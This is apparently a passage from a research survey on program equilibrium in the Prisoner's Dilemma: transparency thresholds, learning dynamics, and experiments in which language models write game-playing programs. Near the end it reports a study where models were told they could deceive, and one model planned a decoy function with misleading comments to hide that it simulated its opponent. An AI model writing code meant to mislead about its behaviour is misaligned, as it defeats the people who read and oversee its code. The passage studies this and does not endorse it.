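If a program that acted like PrudentBot were available, for instance, the mixture of two thirds CooperateBots and one third DupocBots would no longer be an equilibrium. Everyone in that mixture earns 2, but the new program would earn 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 2.67 against it. DupocBot alone would still be an equilibrium. With limits on proof length, though, PrudentBot's second check runs into the same open problem.

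The assumption that computation is free matters more. If running DupocBot reduced its owner's payoff by e, it would spread among DefectBots only if its share of the population were above e/2, so full defection would become stable. CooperateBot would also do better than DupocBot in a cooperative population, as in the cycles described earlier. This reduction can't be negligible, since Duclaux and colleagues call the proof search computationally impractical and prove each outcome instead of running the programs.

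The choice of starting populations matters too. Drawing all combinations of shares with equal probability gives each program an average share of one eighth, which is very different from starting with a population of DefectBots and adding a single DupocBot.

### How much the programs need to know

In a further experiment, Duclaux and colleagues gave the eight programs only beliefs about which opponent they faced. A program now cooperates if the opponents it would cooperate with, if it were sure of facing them, have a total probability of at least α, the caution level. For example, if DupocBot thinks it faces a copy of itself with probability 0.6 and DefectBot with probability 0.4, it cooperates if α is 0.5 and defects if α is 0.7. DupocBot can now be exploited, because it may cooperate with an opponent that turns out to be DefectBot.

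The experiment measures transparency by how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity the belief removes, on a scale from 0 to 1. Beliefs confuse similar programs with each other. In one version, programs are similar if they act alike against most of the library, and in the other if their code has a similar structure. The table shows the lowest transparency at which a fully cooperative equilibrium exists:

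| Caution level α | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Similar behaviour** | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 1 |
| **Similar code** | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1 |

At or above these values, every simulated population reached full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below them, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges of the behavioural version, where they cycled and cooperated about 20% of the time. With α = 0.8 and similar behaviour, raising transparency from 0.47 to 0.48 turns universal defection into universal cooperation.

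More transparency helped here, but Duclaux and colleagues don't prove that it always does. If DupocBot can find the disputed proofs, there is no single transparency threshold. At high caution levels, cooperative equilibria appear at some low levels of transparency, disappear, and return at higher ones. The numbers also depend on the library, because adding a defector that closely resembles DupocBot would make the same observation less useful.

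Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, find a similar threshold when players learn by small adjustments. Each player sets a number. A player's probability of cooperating rises with their own number and, γ times as strongly, with the other player's. Each player keeps changing their own number in whichever direction raises their own payoff. Starting near the point where both cooperate half the time, they move towards cooperation if γ is greater than

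(T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S),

where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for exploiting and S for being exploited. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, this is (4 + 1 − 3 − 0)/(3 + 4 − 1 − 0) = 1/3, the same as the lowest m for mutual cooperation. Cooperating costs 1 and the other player's cooperation is worth 3, so in both cases the other player has to respond at least a third as strongly.

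The learning process may not find this responsiveness by itself. Todorov and colleagues also let it adjust how strongly players respond to each other. The process reached cooperation when players' responses to each other started 1.5 times as strong as their responses to their own numbers, but not reliably when both responses started at zero. The model excludes undetectable deviations, because a player can't set a cooperative number and then defect.

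### Programs written by language models

All these experiments use programs chosen in advance, but in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) let language models write them. They first tested how well models can predict from source code whether a program will cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. On 239 programs, the best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' names were hidden and 84% when all names in the code were meaningless. A player who relied on such a model to read an opponent's program would therefore observe it fairly well but imperfectly.

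In the main experiment, Kimi-K2 wrote Python programs for both players over ten stages. At each stage, it wrote a new program for each player after seeing the opponent's previous program and all earlier results. The two programs then played ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and could read each other's current code while playing. In a second game, the Coin Game, the players collected coins on a grid. A player gained 1 point for taking any coin, but the opponent lost 2 points if the coin was the opponent's colour.

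Each player had one of three instructions. Some only had to maximise their score. Others had to do so as cooperatively as possible without deceiving anyone, while defending themselves if necessary. The rest could mislead their opponents, for example with code that appeared to do something other than what it did.

All three types earned the most against the cooperative type, but exploited it only moderately. Deceptive players didn't do much better than their opponents. Score-maximisers did best in the Coin Game, while the Prisoner's Dilemma had no clear winner.

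In one Coin Game, a deceptive player noticed that its opponent's program was predictable and planned to simulate the opponent's next move. It also planned to include a decoy function that looked like a simple rule, with matching comments. The finished program simulates the opponent's next move but contains neither the decoy nor the comments, so a careful reader could have discovered the method. This one case shows that intending to deceive isn't enough to produce deceptive code.

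The programs mostly read their opponents' code in the first stage. After that, they relied on the history of play, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler and more like tit for tat. The experiment therefore provides less evidence about program equilibrium than about repeated games, in which players can cooperate without reading any code.

A smaller experiment tested cooperation between differently written programs. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the two programs in each pair independently, with instructions to cooperate with similar programs. They cooperated in 85.5% of moves over 20 rounds, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both had cooperated in the previous round. But the instructions also recommended cooperating at first and falling back on tit for tat, so the programs might have cooperated just as often without comparing code.

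Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner applied replicator dynamics to the average payoffs of the three types. In the Coin Game, score-maximisers took over whatever the starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative players and a population of deceptive players were both stable, so the starting shares determined which type won.

They describe the results as approximate program equilibria, but the approximation is rough. The competitors are three sets of instructions given to one model, and each payoff is an average over many different programs. Stability means that neither of the other two sets of instructions does better. A player might still gain by submitting some other program or by giving the model a fourth set of instructions.
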